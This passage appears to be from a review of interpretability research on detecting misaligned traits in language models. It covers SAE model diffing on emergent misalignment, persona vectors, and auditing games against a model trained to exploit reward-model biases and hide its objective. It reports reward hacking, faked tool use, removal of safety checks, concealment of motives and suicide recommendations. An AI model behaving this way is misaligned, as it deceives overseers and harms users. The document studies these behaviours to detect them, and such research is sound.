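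The second disagreement involves reward hacking, where a model gets credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on their tests, for example by skipping them or hard-coding the expected results. The model scored 0% for misalignment, but feature #10 was more active in this model than in one trained on honest answers. It was less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

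Wang and colleagues suspected that the cheating model had subtler faults and wrote three further tests. The model was more likely than its honest counterpart to pretend it had used tools it didn't have, to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal, and to invent facts about events after its training. Researchers had already seen an early version of OpenAI's o3 pretend to use tools. The rise in #10 correctly indicated that something was wrong with the cheating model but did not show what, and steering with #10 did not increase the pretence about tools. A second round of diffing, using questions from the three new tests, found a deception feature, and steering with that feature did increase the pretence. In each case, researchers had to think of a test for the behaviour before they could use the dictionary to look for a cause.

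Feature #10 was also not very active in some models whose misalignment score rose. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on answers and code written by people, whether good or bad, often made it both incoherent and somewhat misaligned, without activating #10 much. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon, in which garbled and provocative answers occasionally happen to be malicious. When they excluded the incoherent models, misalignment was below 1%. They are probably right, but this means that #10 is a warning sign for one route to bad behaviour, not for bad behaviour in general.

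### Searching without the misalignment questions

Both the ranking and the steering relied on questions chosen to bring out misalignment. To find out how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking with 100 prompts from the fine-tuning data, such as requests for code or car advice. Feature #10 and the three sarcastic personas still ranked in the top 100.

This is the closest the study comes to discovering a trait without knowing about it beforehand. Someone who had never heard of emergent misalignment could have diffed the models, read the labels of the top 100 features and found a toxic persona and three sarcastic ones. They would then have had good reason to test the model for harmful behavior. Wang and colleagues say that reading the list might be enough to detect the personas.

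The search might work for readers who don't already know the answer, but the researchers didn't test that. They averaged the ranking over nine datasets that they knew to cause misalignment, and they knew which four features to look for. Other readers would have to pick those four out from about 96 others. The researchers also didn't repeat the steering step without the misalignment questions, and they say they don't know how it would perform. Someone who doesn't know what behaviour to expect wouldn't know what to grade the steered answers for. The relevant features do make it onto a fairly short list without the misalignment questions, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone would pick them out.

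Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were favourable. They already knew about the behaviour, and a model could grade it reliably on a ready-made set of questions without much sampling. The fine-tuning was brief, so the two models had similar activations and a single standard SAE could serve for both. Longer training might require crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on two models together. Because the training data was narrow and the misbehaviour conspicuous, one would also expect the misaligned features to be among those that changed most. The team still became more optimistic about SAEs, which they say helped them find an answer faster than simpler methods of finding directions.

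### The behaviour nobody expected

The same study does report an unforeseen trait, which Wang and colleagues found without using the dictionary. They also tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained for internal use to answer every request. They expected it to comply with harmful requests. But it scored 7% for misalignment before any fine-tuning on bad advice, and about half of the misaligned answers recommended suicide to people who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their lives. Most of the others were unprompted insults or reckless instructions. Wang and colleagues describe the suicide recommendations as a previously unknown behaviour.

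The researchers found this trait using the 44 questions and the grader, although nobody was looking for it. Betley and colleagues had written the questions to study models trained on insecure code. The questions were fairly broad and included some from vulnerable users, such as someone who thinks she is pregnant and whose partner has disappeared. The grading rules were general enough to cover any suggestion that would clearly harm the user. Further fine-tuning the helpful-only model on harmless answers written by people raised its score to as much as three times the original level, mostly because it gave more of the same kinds of answer.

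Although the paper is about the value of feature dictionaries, the researchers found the one trait that surprised them by asking questions and reading the answers. This doesn't prove that the dictionary would have missed the trait, since they didn't report searching for it. Comparing the helpful-only model with the ordinary one might have turned up something relevant.

### What the first search left out

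The original ranking included only features whose activation had risen. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* applied the same analysis to the 1,000 features that had fallen most. The feature with the largest drop, #-1, is most active on web pages that explain things to consumers in a neutral tone and, in conversations, on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought every misaligned model below 1% misalignment, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. The other fallen features that reduced misalignment when restored were related to answering questions and giving advice.

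Turning up many of these features could realign a misaligned model, but turning them down did little to misalign a healthy one. Adjusting the toxic persona feature could do both. OpenAI concludes that training on bad advice both strengthens a bad character and weakens the usual helpful one. The first search found a real cause of the misalignment, but it missed the weakening of the helpful character because its ranking rule excluded the features involved.

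Another problem with the ranking is that a feature can change a great deal without causing anything. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried to rank features by their effects instead. They worked with a single misaligned model and collected 35 pairs of answers, one acceptable and one misaligned, to the same questions. For each answer they estimated how much a feature had contributed:

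attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many texts, and g is the gradient, which is how much the model's loss on the answer changes for a small change in the activation. If the activation is 4 units above average along a feature's direction and each further unit lowers the loss by 0.5, the attribution is 2. A feature equally far above average with no effect on the answer gets an attribution of zero. Averaging the attribution over tokens and subtracting the value for the acceptable answer estimates how much the feature contributed to making the bad answer more likely.

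The 100 features with the highest values included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 that had risen most. Dupre la Tour and Mossing repeated the exercise on a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed users' beliefs, and the same feature came first in both cases. It is active on angry political argument, and steering with it makes a model provocative and inflammatory. It was also the strongest feature for producing the bad behaviour in each case. It is surprising that one feature drives both malice and excessive agreement, and this would have been hard to guess from the behaviour alone. But the method needs examples of the behaviour sorted into good and bad, so it is even less suited than diffing to finding a behaviour nobody has noticed.

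### Smaller models with public weights

GPT-4o's weights are private, so outsiders can't repeat the original search, but two groups have run similar ones on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Arditi and Chen (2025) began the work in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* before they learned of OpenAI's. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B on bad medical advice. They then averaged each model's activations just before its reply, subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's, and listed the 200 features, out of 131,072, whose directions were most similar to the difference. This difference is essentially a contrastive direction, and they used the dictionary to interpret it.

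Arditi and Chen picked ten features from each list by hand, using Claude's labels for the features, its ratings of their relevance to misalignment, and a steering test on 32 multiple-choice questions. The Llama features included an evil persona that responds to jailbreaks, psychological manipulation, and a liking for nonsense. The Qwen features included sarcasm, sadism and fictional villains. Removing the ten features from a model substantially reduced its misalignment but didn't eliminate it. The lists were also fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, 145 of the 200 Llama features and 158 of the 200 Qwen features appeared every time.

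Arditi and Chen found that many of the same features also rose after fine-tuning on good medical advice, though usually by less, which makes them harder to use as an early warning. This puzzled them, and they suggest, with very little confidence, that the original training suppresses these features so strongly that any fine-tuning brings them back a bit. If so, someone who compared a harmless model's features before and after fine-tuning could find an evil persona among those that rose, and would need a comparison with a model fine-tuned on good data to know whether to worry.

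In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models separately on good and bad answers in medicine, law and security. They compared the two fine-tuned versions with each other rather than with the original, so features that rise with any training in medicine, for example, should cancel out. Most of the 200 features with the largest increases in each subject had nothing to do with alignment. Some detected particular tokens or the structure of a prompt. From the rest, they chose about 30 per model by reading the labels, and steered the well-behaved models with each one. They counted only results with at most 10% incoherent answers.

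| Model | Misaligned answers after bad fine-tuning | Features chosen | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25–35% | 29 | 9 | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | 39 | 7 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27% | 33 | 4 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21–27% | 25 | 5 | 16% |

About a fifth of the chosen features caused misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3, responds to attempts to put the assistant into an "evil" mode and is much like GPT-4o's toxic persona feature. Three of the four Llama features that caused misalignment were also on Arditi and Chen's list, which came from the same dictionary. As in GPT-4o, a feature's rank did not predict how well it steered the model.

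The labels did help. For three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 features drawn at random from the same lists of 200. The random features' highest misalignment rates averaged between 0.06% and 0.2%, compared with 2% to 5% for the features chosen by label. This result is more encouraging than that of DeLeeuw and colleagues, who adjusted over a hundred features related to deception and found that the model went on lying. Labels may have been more useful to Vetter and colleagues because they read them only for features that had changed in a misaligned model.

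They also fine-tuned models on the 1,000 web documents that most activated each of 23 features, and the feature's activation rose in 21 cases. For the three features they followed up, training on documents written by people didn't produce coherent misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did, in up to 10% of answers. A persona feature can therefore become more active without the behaviour that usually goes with it. This is another reason to respond to an increase by testing the model rather than concluding that it is misaligned.

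All of this depends on knowing what kind of label to look for. Vetter and colleagues prioritized jailbreaks, toxicity, manipulation and sarcasm because earlier searches had found them, and acknowledge that they may have missed features with more innocent labels. Wang and colleagues steered with all 1,000 of their candidates before interpreting the best ones. This is how they found "first-person narrative", one of their ten, which someone choosing features by label would almost certainly have passed over.

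## Whether a direction chosen in advance would have found the same trait

The toxic persona is a good test of whether finding a trait requires an SAE, because several groups have studied emergent misalignment without one.

### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

SAEs do badly in large benchmarks, yet researchers keep reporting useful discoveries with them. Peng and colleagues think both findings are right, because SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to working with known ones. Simpler methods usually work better when the researcher already has a concept in mind, such as when detecting texts about dogs or making a model less sycophantic. But a researcher who wants to find out what makes people click on a headline doesn't yet have the concept. A method that has to start from a named concept can't find it, whereas an SAE provides a long list of features to choose from.

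They give two reasons why SAEs do worse than other methods on known concepts. An SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, so a classifier that uses only the features has less information than one that uses the activation. It is also hard to steer a model better than a prompt does, because developers train models to follow instructions. Both weaknesses matter less for discovery. A feature that misses half the headlines about protests is a poor detector, but a researcher can still get the idea from it that protests attract readers.

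The paper's best evidence comes from an earlier study of headlines and political speeches, led by Rajiv Movva, one of the paper's lead authors. Movva's group trained an SAE on numerical representations of whole texts, picked the features that predicted an outcome such as clicks, and turned the features' labels into hypotheses. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models or from prompting a language model, and raters found them more helpful. In the other main example, a model wrote a rhyming couplet. A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that ended with that word, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

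The couplet is a nice finding, but Peng and colleagues don't mention any rival method that failed to find it. Tasks with known concepts have right answers, so researchers can easily compare a dozen methods on them. They seldom compare methods for making discoveries. Some of the apparent difference between inputs and outputs may therefore come from how strictly researchers have tested each.

### The benchmarks

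In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. For each task they trained small classifiers, called probes, on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared these with five standard methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations.

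They then imitated a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With SAE probes among the options, this practitioner would have chosen one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data would have been slightly worse than without them. The researchers had expected SAE features to help when there were few examples, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong, because a ready-made set of concepts should make the right rule easier to guess. On average, they saw no improvement in any of these conditions. SAE probes also often did worse than the other methods when the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language.

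Kantamneni and colleagues also used feature labels to look for spurious correlations and mistakes in the datasets. Nobody had specified these flaws beforehand, so this was a small test of discovery. The SAE looked promising at first, but simple methods without one gave similar results. This counts against a strict version of the input-output rule, although looking for a flaw in one dataset is a much narrower search than looking for a trait in a model.

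The second benchmark, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), also covers steering. It uses 500 concepts, with examples of each written by a language model. Every supervised method trains on 144 examples per concept, half of which contain the concept. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines fluency, relevance to the request and presence of the concept.

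| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Contrastive direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Contrastive directions beat SAE features at both tasks, though prompting was far better than either for steering. Peng and colleagues recount that after these two benchmarks, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced it would give SAE research a lower priority.

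Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 because the dictionaries often contained a feature that tracked the concept well, but it wasn't the one with the matching label. Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts from the SAEs' own automatic labels, so a feature with a wrong label was tested on a concept it didn't represent. They accept that poor labels explain at least part of the result, and add that automatic labels tend to describe single tokens and miss higher-level abstractions. Character traits are such abstractions, so the benchmark is weaker evidence about traits than about concepts in general.

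Better labels do help. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features of Gemma 2 9B with the tags that people had put on their Stack Exchange posts. They kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag in each forum and tuned the steering strength for each pair. On several forums the features steered about as well as LoRA had in the earlier benchmark, though not as well as prompting. This shows that a well-labelled feature can steer a model effectively. But because Jørgensen and Hansen picked the best-fitting pairs from all the features and tags, it doesn't show that a dictionary will have such a feature for a concept chosen in advance.

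Some researchers use sparse autoencoders even for traits named in advance. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), for example, ranks the features of a DeepSeek model by how much they promote or suppress each of several personality traits. Given the benchmark evidence, a contrastive direction would be the more obvious choice.

### From a trait's name to a direction

The most developed supervised method for character traits is the persona vector, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. It is a contrastive direction that a researcher can make from little more than a trait's name and a short description. A language model expands these into opposing instructions, questions likely to bring out the trait, and a rubric for grading replies. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses a version with five pairs of instructions, 20 questions for building the vector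 and another 20 for testing it. In the prompts for "evil" in *Steering at the Source* (2026), one instruction is to prioritise cruelty and its partner is to prioritise kindness. The model being studied answers the questions under both instructions, which gives two sets of replies to compare.

Chen and colleagues made vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (a tendency to make up facts). According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the vectors predicted and controlled the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produced. A model whose activations had moved further along the evil vector tended to give more malicious answers, and the other two vectors worked the same way. Adding a vector brought out its trait, and subtracting it suppressed the trait.

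This weakens the case that finding emergent misalignment required a dictionary. If a developer had routinely checked these three vectors after every round of fine-tuning, they would have seen a model trained on bad medical advice move along the evil vector. That would have warned them even if they had never heard of emergent misalignment. Making the vector requires only the word "evil" and some idea of what it means, not a misaligned model. Chen and colleagues published after Betley and colleagues had described the behaviour, so their work doesn't test whether a developer would have chosen the evil vector beforehand. But a developer listing bad traits would very likely have put evil near the top.

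### One direction for emergent misalignment

Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a direction for misalignment without having to name the trait first. They took a model that was already misaligned, sorted its answers into misaligned and aligned ones, and computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations. Removing this single direction from other models, which had learned from different bad advice, greatly reduced their misalignment too. The separately trained models had apparently learned much the same internal representation of misalignment. Wang and colleagues cite this result, so the sparse autoencoder was not the first method to find a direction that controls the behaviour.

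Later evidence supports the convergence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared separately trained, misaligned versions of Qwen2.5 14B. Their shared direction had a similarity of 0.90 between versions, compared with 0.11 for a baseline.

Nadaf also built directions before any misalignment existed. He ran the unmodified model on the same neutral replies twice, first with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless, then with one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the replies were identical, any difference in the activations had to come from how the model represented the speaker. Four unrelated subjects, including code and sport, gave largely overlapping sets of directions. Blocking the shared directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random ones made no difference.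 Adding the shared directions to the unmodified model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

Blocking also stopped the model from learning most of the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, which may be why the misalignment didn't spread. The results also come from only one model. The main reservation for the present question is that "reckless versus cautious" was an obvious contrast to try, because by 2026 it was widely known in the field that training on reckless advice can make models malicious. Nadaf shows that a direction chosen before training can be enough when the person choosing it already knows what trait to expect.

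Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't fit neatly on either side of the line that Peng and colleagues draw, because the behaviour was an input, which researchers could already grade, while its cause was an output. Soligo and colleagues found a cause using only graded answers, which is unexpected under the simplest version of the argument. But the direction they found was a list of numbers with a known effect and no description. Someone has to interpret such a direction to say what it represents, and a dictionary can help with that, as it did for Arditi and Chen.

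### What the dictionary added

The OpenAI team reported that searching SAE features was fast. This is plausible, because steering with a thousand ready-made candidates is easy to automate. But someone must first train the SAE, while a persona vector needs only a few hundred replies, so the search is quick mainly for a developer who already has an SAE.

A stronger claim is that the dictionary divides the behaviour more finely than a single misalignment direction, which combines everything that separates malicious answers from acceptable ones. GPT-4o's toxic and sarcastic features had different effects. Vetter and colleagues saw a similar division in Gemma 2 9B, where the three strongest features produced different kinds of bad answer to the same prompt. One made the model say that all people should worship it, another made it lay down rules about gender, and the third produced rhetoric about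 mobilising the masses.

The divisions also matter for correcting a model. In the same model, turning down the megalomania feature brought misalignment close to 1%, whichever bad advice had caused it. Turning down the feature that was best at causing misalignment did not reliably remove it. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works best when the feature matches the mechanism behind a particular model's misalignment. Someone with only an evil vector could see that a model had become worse but would know less about which of these mechanisms was responsible.

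Sarcasm is probably the best candidate for a trait researchers would have missed. It wasn't among Chen and colleagues' three traits, and someone worried about malicious AI wouldn't naturally start by measuring irony. The link makes sense in hindsight, since people who give absurdly bad advice are often joking. But sarcasm is a familiar trait, and a list as long as Lu and colleagues' 240 traits could easily include it. The search showed that this familiar concept was relevant, which is all Peng and colleagues mean by discovering an unknown.

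Searching features can also reveal traits that became weaker. OpenAI reported weaker assistant features, and Vetter and colleagues found declines in features for refusal, responding to a crisis and empathetic language. A researcher could make a vector for each of these, but would have had little reason to if their list consisted of vices.

### Comparing persona vectors with the dictionary

The natural experiment would be to search one ordinary model for traits with both methods and compare the results, but no 2026 study appears to have done this. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) came closest with a side experiment in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They had trained a crosscoder, or two-model dictionary, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They computed Chen and colleagues' three persona vectors for Llama and measured the cosine similarity between each vector and all 131,072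 crosscoder features. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Persona vector | Best match | Label of the closest feature |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 0.38 | First-person and emotional language with narcissistic personalities |
| Evil | 0.35 | Torture, sexual violence and sadistic behaviour |
| Hallucinating | 0.26 | Formal, professional or technical writing |

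These cosines are low, though well above chance. Activations in this model have 4,096 dimensions, so the best match among 131,072 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.07. Squaring a cosine gives the share of a vector's squared length that lies along the feature, so the best single features account for about 14%, 12% and 7% of the three vectors.

The dictionary may still represent all three traits, because a combination of features can form a direction that no single feature matches. For example, a vector made of seven perpendicular features in equal parts has a cosine similarity of only 1/√7, or 0.38, with each of them, yet the seven together rebuild it exactly. Jiralerspong and Bricken interpret their results this way. The ten features nearest to the evil vector include ones for sadism, manipulation, fraud and attempts to get round safety measures, which is a fair breakdown of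 what people mean by evil.

They also have some causal evidence. They transferred each persona vector to Qwen by taking the shared features most similar to it and averaging the corresponding directions in Qwen, weighted by similarity. Steering with the result made Qwen flatter users, invent Nobel Prize winners or reply manipulatively, depending on the vector. Together, the features must have captured enough of each trait to reproduce it in another model. There are too few published examples to show how reliably this works.

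Some of the mismatch may come from flaws in the persona vectors. The ten features nearest to the hallucinating vector include ones for numbered lists, corporate and legal language, and the colons and spaces that separate items of data. A model told to make things up may also write more formally, and that formality would end up in the vector, as French did in the toy "sarcasm" direction. Low similarity to a mixed vector is therefore only weak evidence that the dictionary lacks the trait itself.

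For discovery, the labels matter more than the cosines. Someone who saw the evil vector's ten features rise together would suspect something bad, but if the hallucinating vector's ten features rose, they would probably conclude that the model had become more businesslike. The closest thing to a clue is a label about satirical news with fictional scenarios. If hallucination shows up in a dictionary only as a mixture of formatting and tone, a search that reads features one at a time is likely to miss it, while a persona vector will catch it. This failure is not proven, because another feature might respond to invented facts without pointing in the vector's direction.

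Persona vectors may have an advantage on traits such as dishonesty partly because of how researchers train SAEs. An ordinary SAE reconstructs each token's activation separately, while such a trait belongs to a whole reply. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, instead trained an SAE on the average activation over each turn of a conversation. They compared the two kinds on a reply which wrongly stated that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE's included "Confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts". Der and colleagues picked their examples by hand to show the contrast, but a language model acting as judge also rated the averaged features as more complete descriptions of replies. The persona-vector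 method also averages over a reply, so its advantage on such traits may come less from supervision than from this averaging.

### A list of thousands of traits

Building a supervised direction requires someone to think of the trait first, but a language model could do this. It could propose ten thousand traits, write contrasting instructions for each, and use them to build a vector. After every round of training, the developer would rank the vectors by how far the model being trained had moved along them, as Wang and colleagues did with features. Each vector would already be named after the trait it was built to represent, so the developer wouldn't have to guess a label afterwards.

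Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Wu and colleagues report a cost of under $0.00006 per example, so writing 144 examples for each of 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140. They released contrastive directions on this scale, which form the largest supervised dictionary of this kind. However, they took their list of concepts from the labels of an SAE, which is trained without supervision.

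The standard objection to choosing directions in advance is that a list can't include a trait its author hasn't thought of. Peng and colleagues make this point about a related method, in which experts or language models choose the concepts before training, which requires identifying them beforehand. The objection is correct but weaker than it seems, because language models are trained on descriptions of nearly every trait people have written about. Most of the traits in this debate, including evil, flattery and sarcasm, are among the most common. An unlisted trait may also show up as movement along several listed directions, as the evil vector shows up across several features.

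Searching a dictionary is also limited by what a language model can think of, because a language model usually writes the labels. If it has no concept for what a feature represents, it gives the feature a vague or wrong label, and the searcher passes over it. But labelling is easier than listing traits in advance, because the labeller only needs to recognise what a set of passages has in common, whereas someone writing a list has to think of the trait without any evidence. In Movva's comparison on headlines and speeches, selecting and labelling features produced better hypotheses than prompting a language model did, which gives this some support. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent comparison for character traits.

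The list is likely to do worst on traits that are ordinary in themselves but appear only in particular circumstances. The suicide recommendations from the helpful-only GPT-4o are an example. Any long list would include "callous", and the model's activations on those replies might have shifted along a vector for it. But the test questions would also have had to include some from people in difficulty, as would the texts chosen for a dictionary search.

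## Searching for a planted objective: the model trained to please its reward model

Researchers who plant a trait in a model know what it is from the start, whereas they had to discover the cause of emergent misalignment. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked people who didn't know the objective to find it. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of people and with several kinds of tool, including SAEs trained on different texts. These later experiments show how much an SAE's success can depend on the text used to train it.

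### The model and its secret

Developers usually finish training a chat model by rewarding it for replies that people would like. Collecting human ratings for every reply would be too slow, so they train a second network, the reward model, to predict the ratings, and use its scores instead. Reward models make mistakes. If one scores long replies slightly too high, for example, the chat model learns to ramble. A chat model with information about such mistakes could exploit them on purpose, and Anthropic trained its test model to do this.

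*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its developers first trained it on text that included synthetic documents about a fictional academic paper. The paper, attributed to a group at the University of Oxford, lists 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. They range from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The developers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

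The researchers kept the other five biases back as a test. *When AI Snitches*, an account of the project by the software company Maxim AI, says the model acted on those too, although it had only read about them. This suggests that it had learned to do whatever reward models score highly, rather than learning 47 separate habits. What it read also gave it a reason to hide this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that one of the listed biases is that reward models give extremely low scores to replies admitting that flaws in training may affect a model's behaviour.

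Anyone who asks the model for enough recipes will notice the chocolate. Winning the game is harder, because the auditor has to discover that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models.

Four teams of researchers tried to find the planted objective in 2025. Maxim AI reports that the three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all succeeded by finding the synthetic documents, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. The successful teams used SAEs along with other tools, so their success doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

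### The automated investigator

People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), also from Anthropic, replaced the human players with an agent, a language model that uses tools to work through a long task by itself. The agent could talk to the test model, search its training data and inspect its SAE features. Since an agent can start afresh any number of times, the researchers could measure how much each tool helped.

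In one run, the agent's interpretability tools led it to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent asked the model for advice about a trip to Switzerland, and the model suggested packing bottled water. This confirmed the suspicion, but the agent still had to find the reason for the habit.

Under realistic conditions, the agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The combining agent started from ten reports, according to Boyer (2025), a set of reading-group notes that shares the title of the work it discusses, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. If each report independently had a 13% chance of being right, about 75% of sets of ten would contain at least one right answer (1 − 0.87¹⁰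 ≈ 0.75). On that assumption, the combining agent quite often received a right answer and didn't recognise it.

Boyer reports that the best set-up succeeded 44% of the time and concludes that conversation was not enough without either the interpretability tools or a search of the training data by meaning. The agent also did far worse when the interpretability tools covered all three of the model's training datasets. Only the first contained the synthetic documents, so adding the others made the relevant material harder to find. This probably explains much of the gap between 44% and 13%. All these rates may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers developed the agent on the same game they used to test it.

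This evidence for SAEs depends on the text used to train them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the test model but failed with one trained on text that left out the synthetic documents, even though the test model and its hidden objective were the same.

### A search engine for the training data

The SAE's loss helps explain this result. A dictionary has a limited number of entries, and training gives one to a concept only if this lowers the average loss over the training text. Suppose a feature for "known biases of reward models" would lower the loss by 20 on each token where the concept is present. If that is one token in a thousand, the feature lowers the average loss by 0.02, which may be enough for it to get an entry. If the text never mentions such biases, the feature doesn't lower the loss at all. The model can still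 represent the concept, but the SAE has to reconstruct it from features learned for other purposes.

Labels also depend on the text. Suppose an auditor asks the test model for a recipe, sees which features are active and reads the passages their labels are based on. If those passages come from the synthetic documents, the auditor will read that reward models like chocolate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an SAE used this way is only a complicated form of semantic search (searching by meaning rather than by exact words), because it retrieves text that already contains the answer.

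Such a search engine is useful because a feature can lead an auditor from a model's behaviour to the relevant text before the auditor has thought of a query. A developer also has its own training data and can train an SAE on it. But in this game the query wasn't hard to think of. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later let agents search only the text from the first stage of training, the agents often tried "reward model" or something similar and found the documents almost immediately.

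The more serious difficulty is that there may be no document describing a real hidden objective. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, points out that the text responsible might be extremely rare, or that no particular text might be responsible. A model could also put an idea together from hints scattered across many documents, none of which states it, and a search engine would then have nothing to retrieve.

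This may be why the search for the toxic persona went better. OpenAI trained that SAE on ordinary text before anyone misaligned the model, and ordinary text has many villains. An SAE trained this way has many features for traits that people often write about, but it is much less likely to have one for a motive that hardly anyone has described, which is the kind of trait searchers would most need help to find.

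### Describing an activation in words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a method that does away with the fixed dictionary. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. One, the verbaliser, takes an activation and writes a few short paragraphs describing it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to make the reconstruction error small:

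loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the verbaliser's description of it, and R(z) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from z. This is the same squared error as in an SAE's loss, except that the activation is reconstructed from text instead of a list of feature strengths.

In the toy space from earlier, the activation (3, 4, 1) stood for sarcasm in French. If the description mentions only sarcasm, the reconstructor might produce (3, 4, 0), with a squared error of 1. If it also mentions French, the reconstructor can produce (3, 4, 1), with no error. Training therefore favours the fuller description, even though nobody specified that the verbaliser should describe tone or language.

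Both networks start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activation in place of one token in its prompt. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, followed by a learned linear map. It learns by regression to match the original activation. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of an activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

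A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense because it was never trained on inputs with an activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned both networks on texts by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Opus passages cut off at a random point and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" there. After this fine-tuning, the NLA typically explained 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%. Nobody names a trait at any point, but the researchers' expectations enter through Opus's texts, which teach the verbaliser what a description of an activation should look like. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

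The loss doesn't require the descriptions to mean what they seem to mean, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code that hides the information in word order or punctuation. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

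NLAs are attractive for a search mainly because the verbaliser can describe any idea it has words for, even if an SAE's dictionary would have no feature for it. They also need no separate labelling step. Their main drawback is the amount of computation they require. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. An SAE needs only a small calculation per token. Anthropic nevertheless used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

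### The game without the documents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the model with the planted objective. They trained an NLA and an SAE at the same layer, just before the middle of the model, on generic text that excluded the synthetic documents. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no information about the original game. It had to report the root cause and as many of the odd habits as it could find. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Because the agent and its software were new, the results aren't directly comparable with those from 2025.

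| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the SAE | Effect of the NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable improvement | Wins rise from under 3% to 12–15% |
| All training data | No reliable improvement | More wins |
| Only the data containing the synthetic documents | No reliable improvement | No benefit, because search alone does well |

Anthropic reports these percentages and says that agents without an NLA succeeded in under 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. An agent with an NLA still failed in at least 85% of its runs, but it sometimes succeeded without seeing any of the text used to plant the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen agents do this with earlier tools.

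According to the agents' reports, the SAE had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connects them. This is to be expected of an SAE trained on generic text, which contains plenty about chocolate but very little about the faults of reward models. The chocolate feature was accurate, but asking the model for a few recipes would have revealed the same bias.

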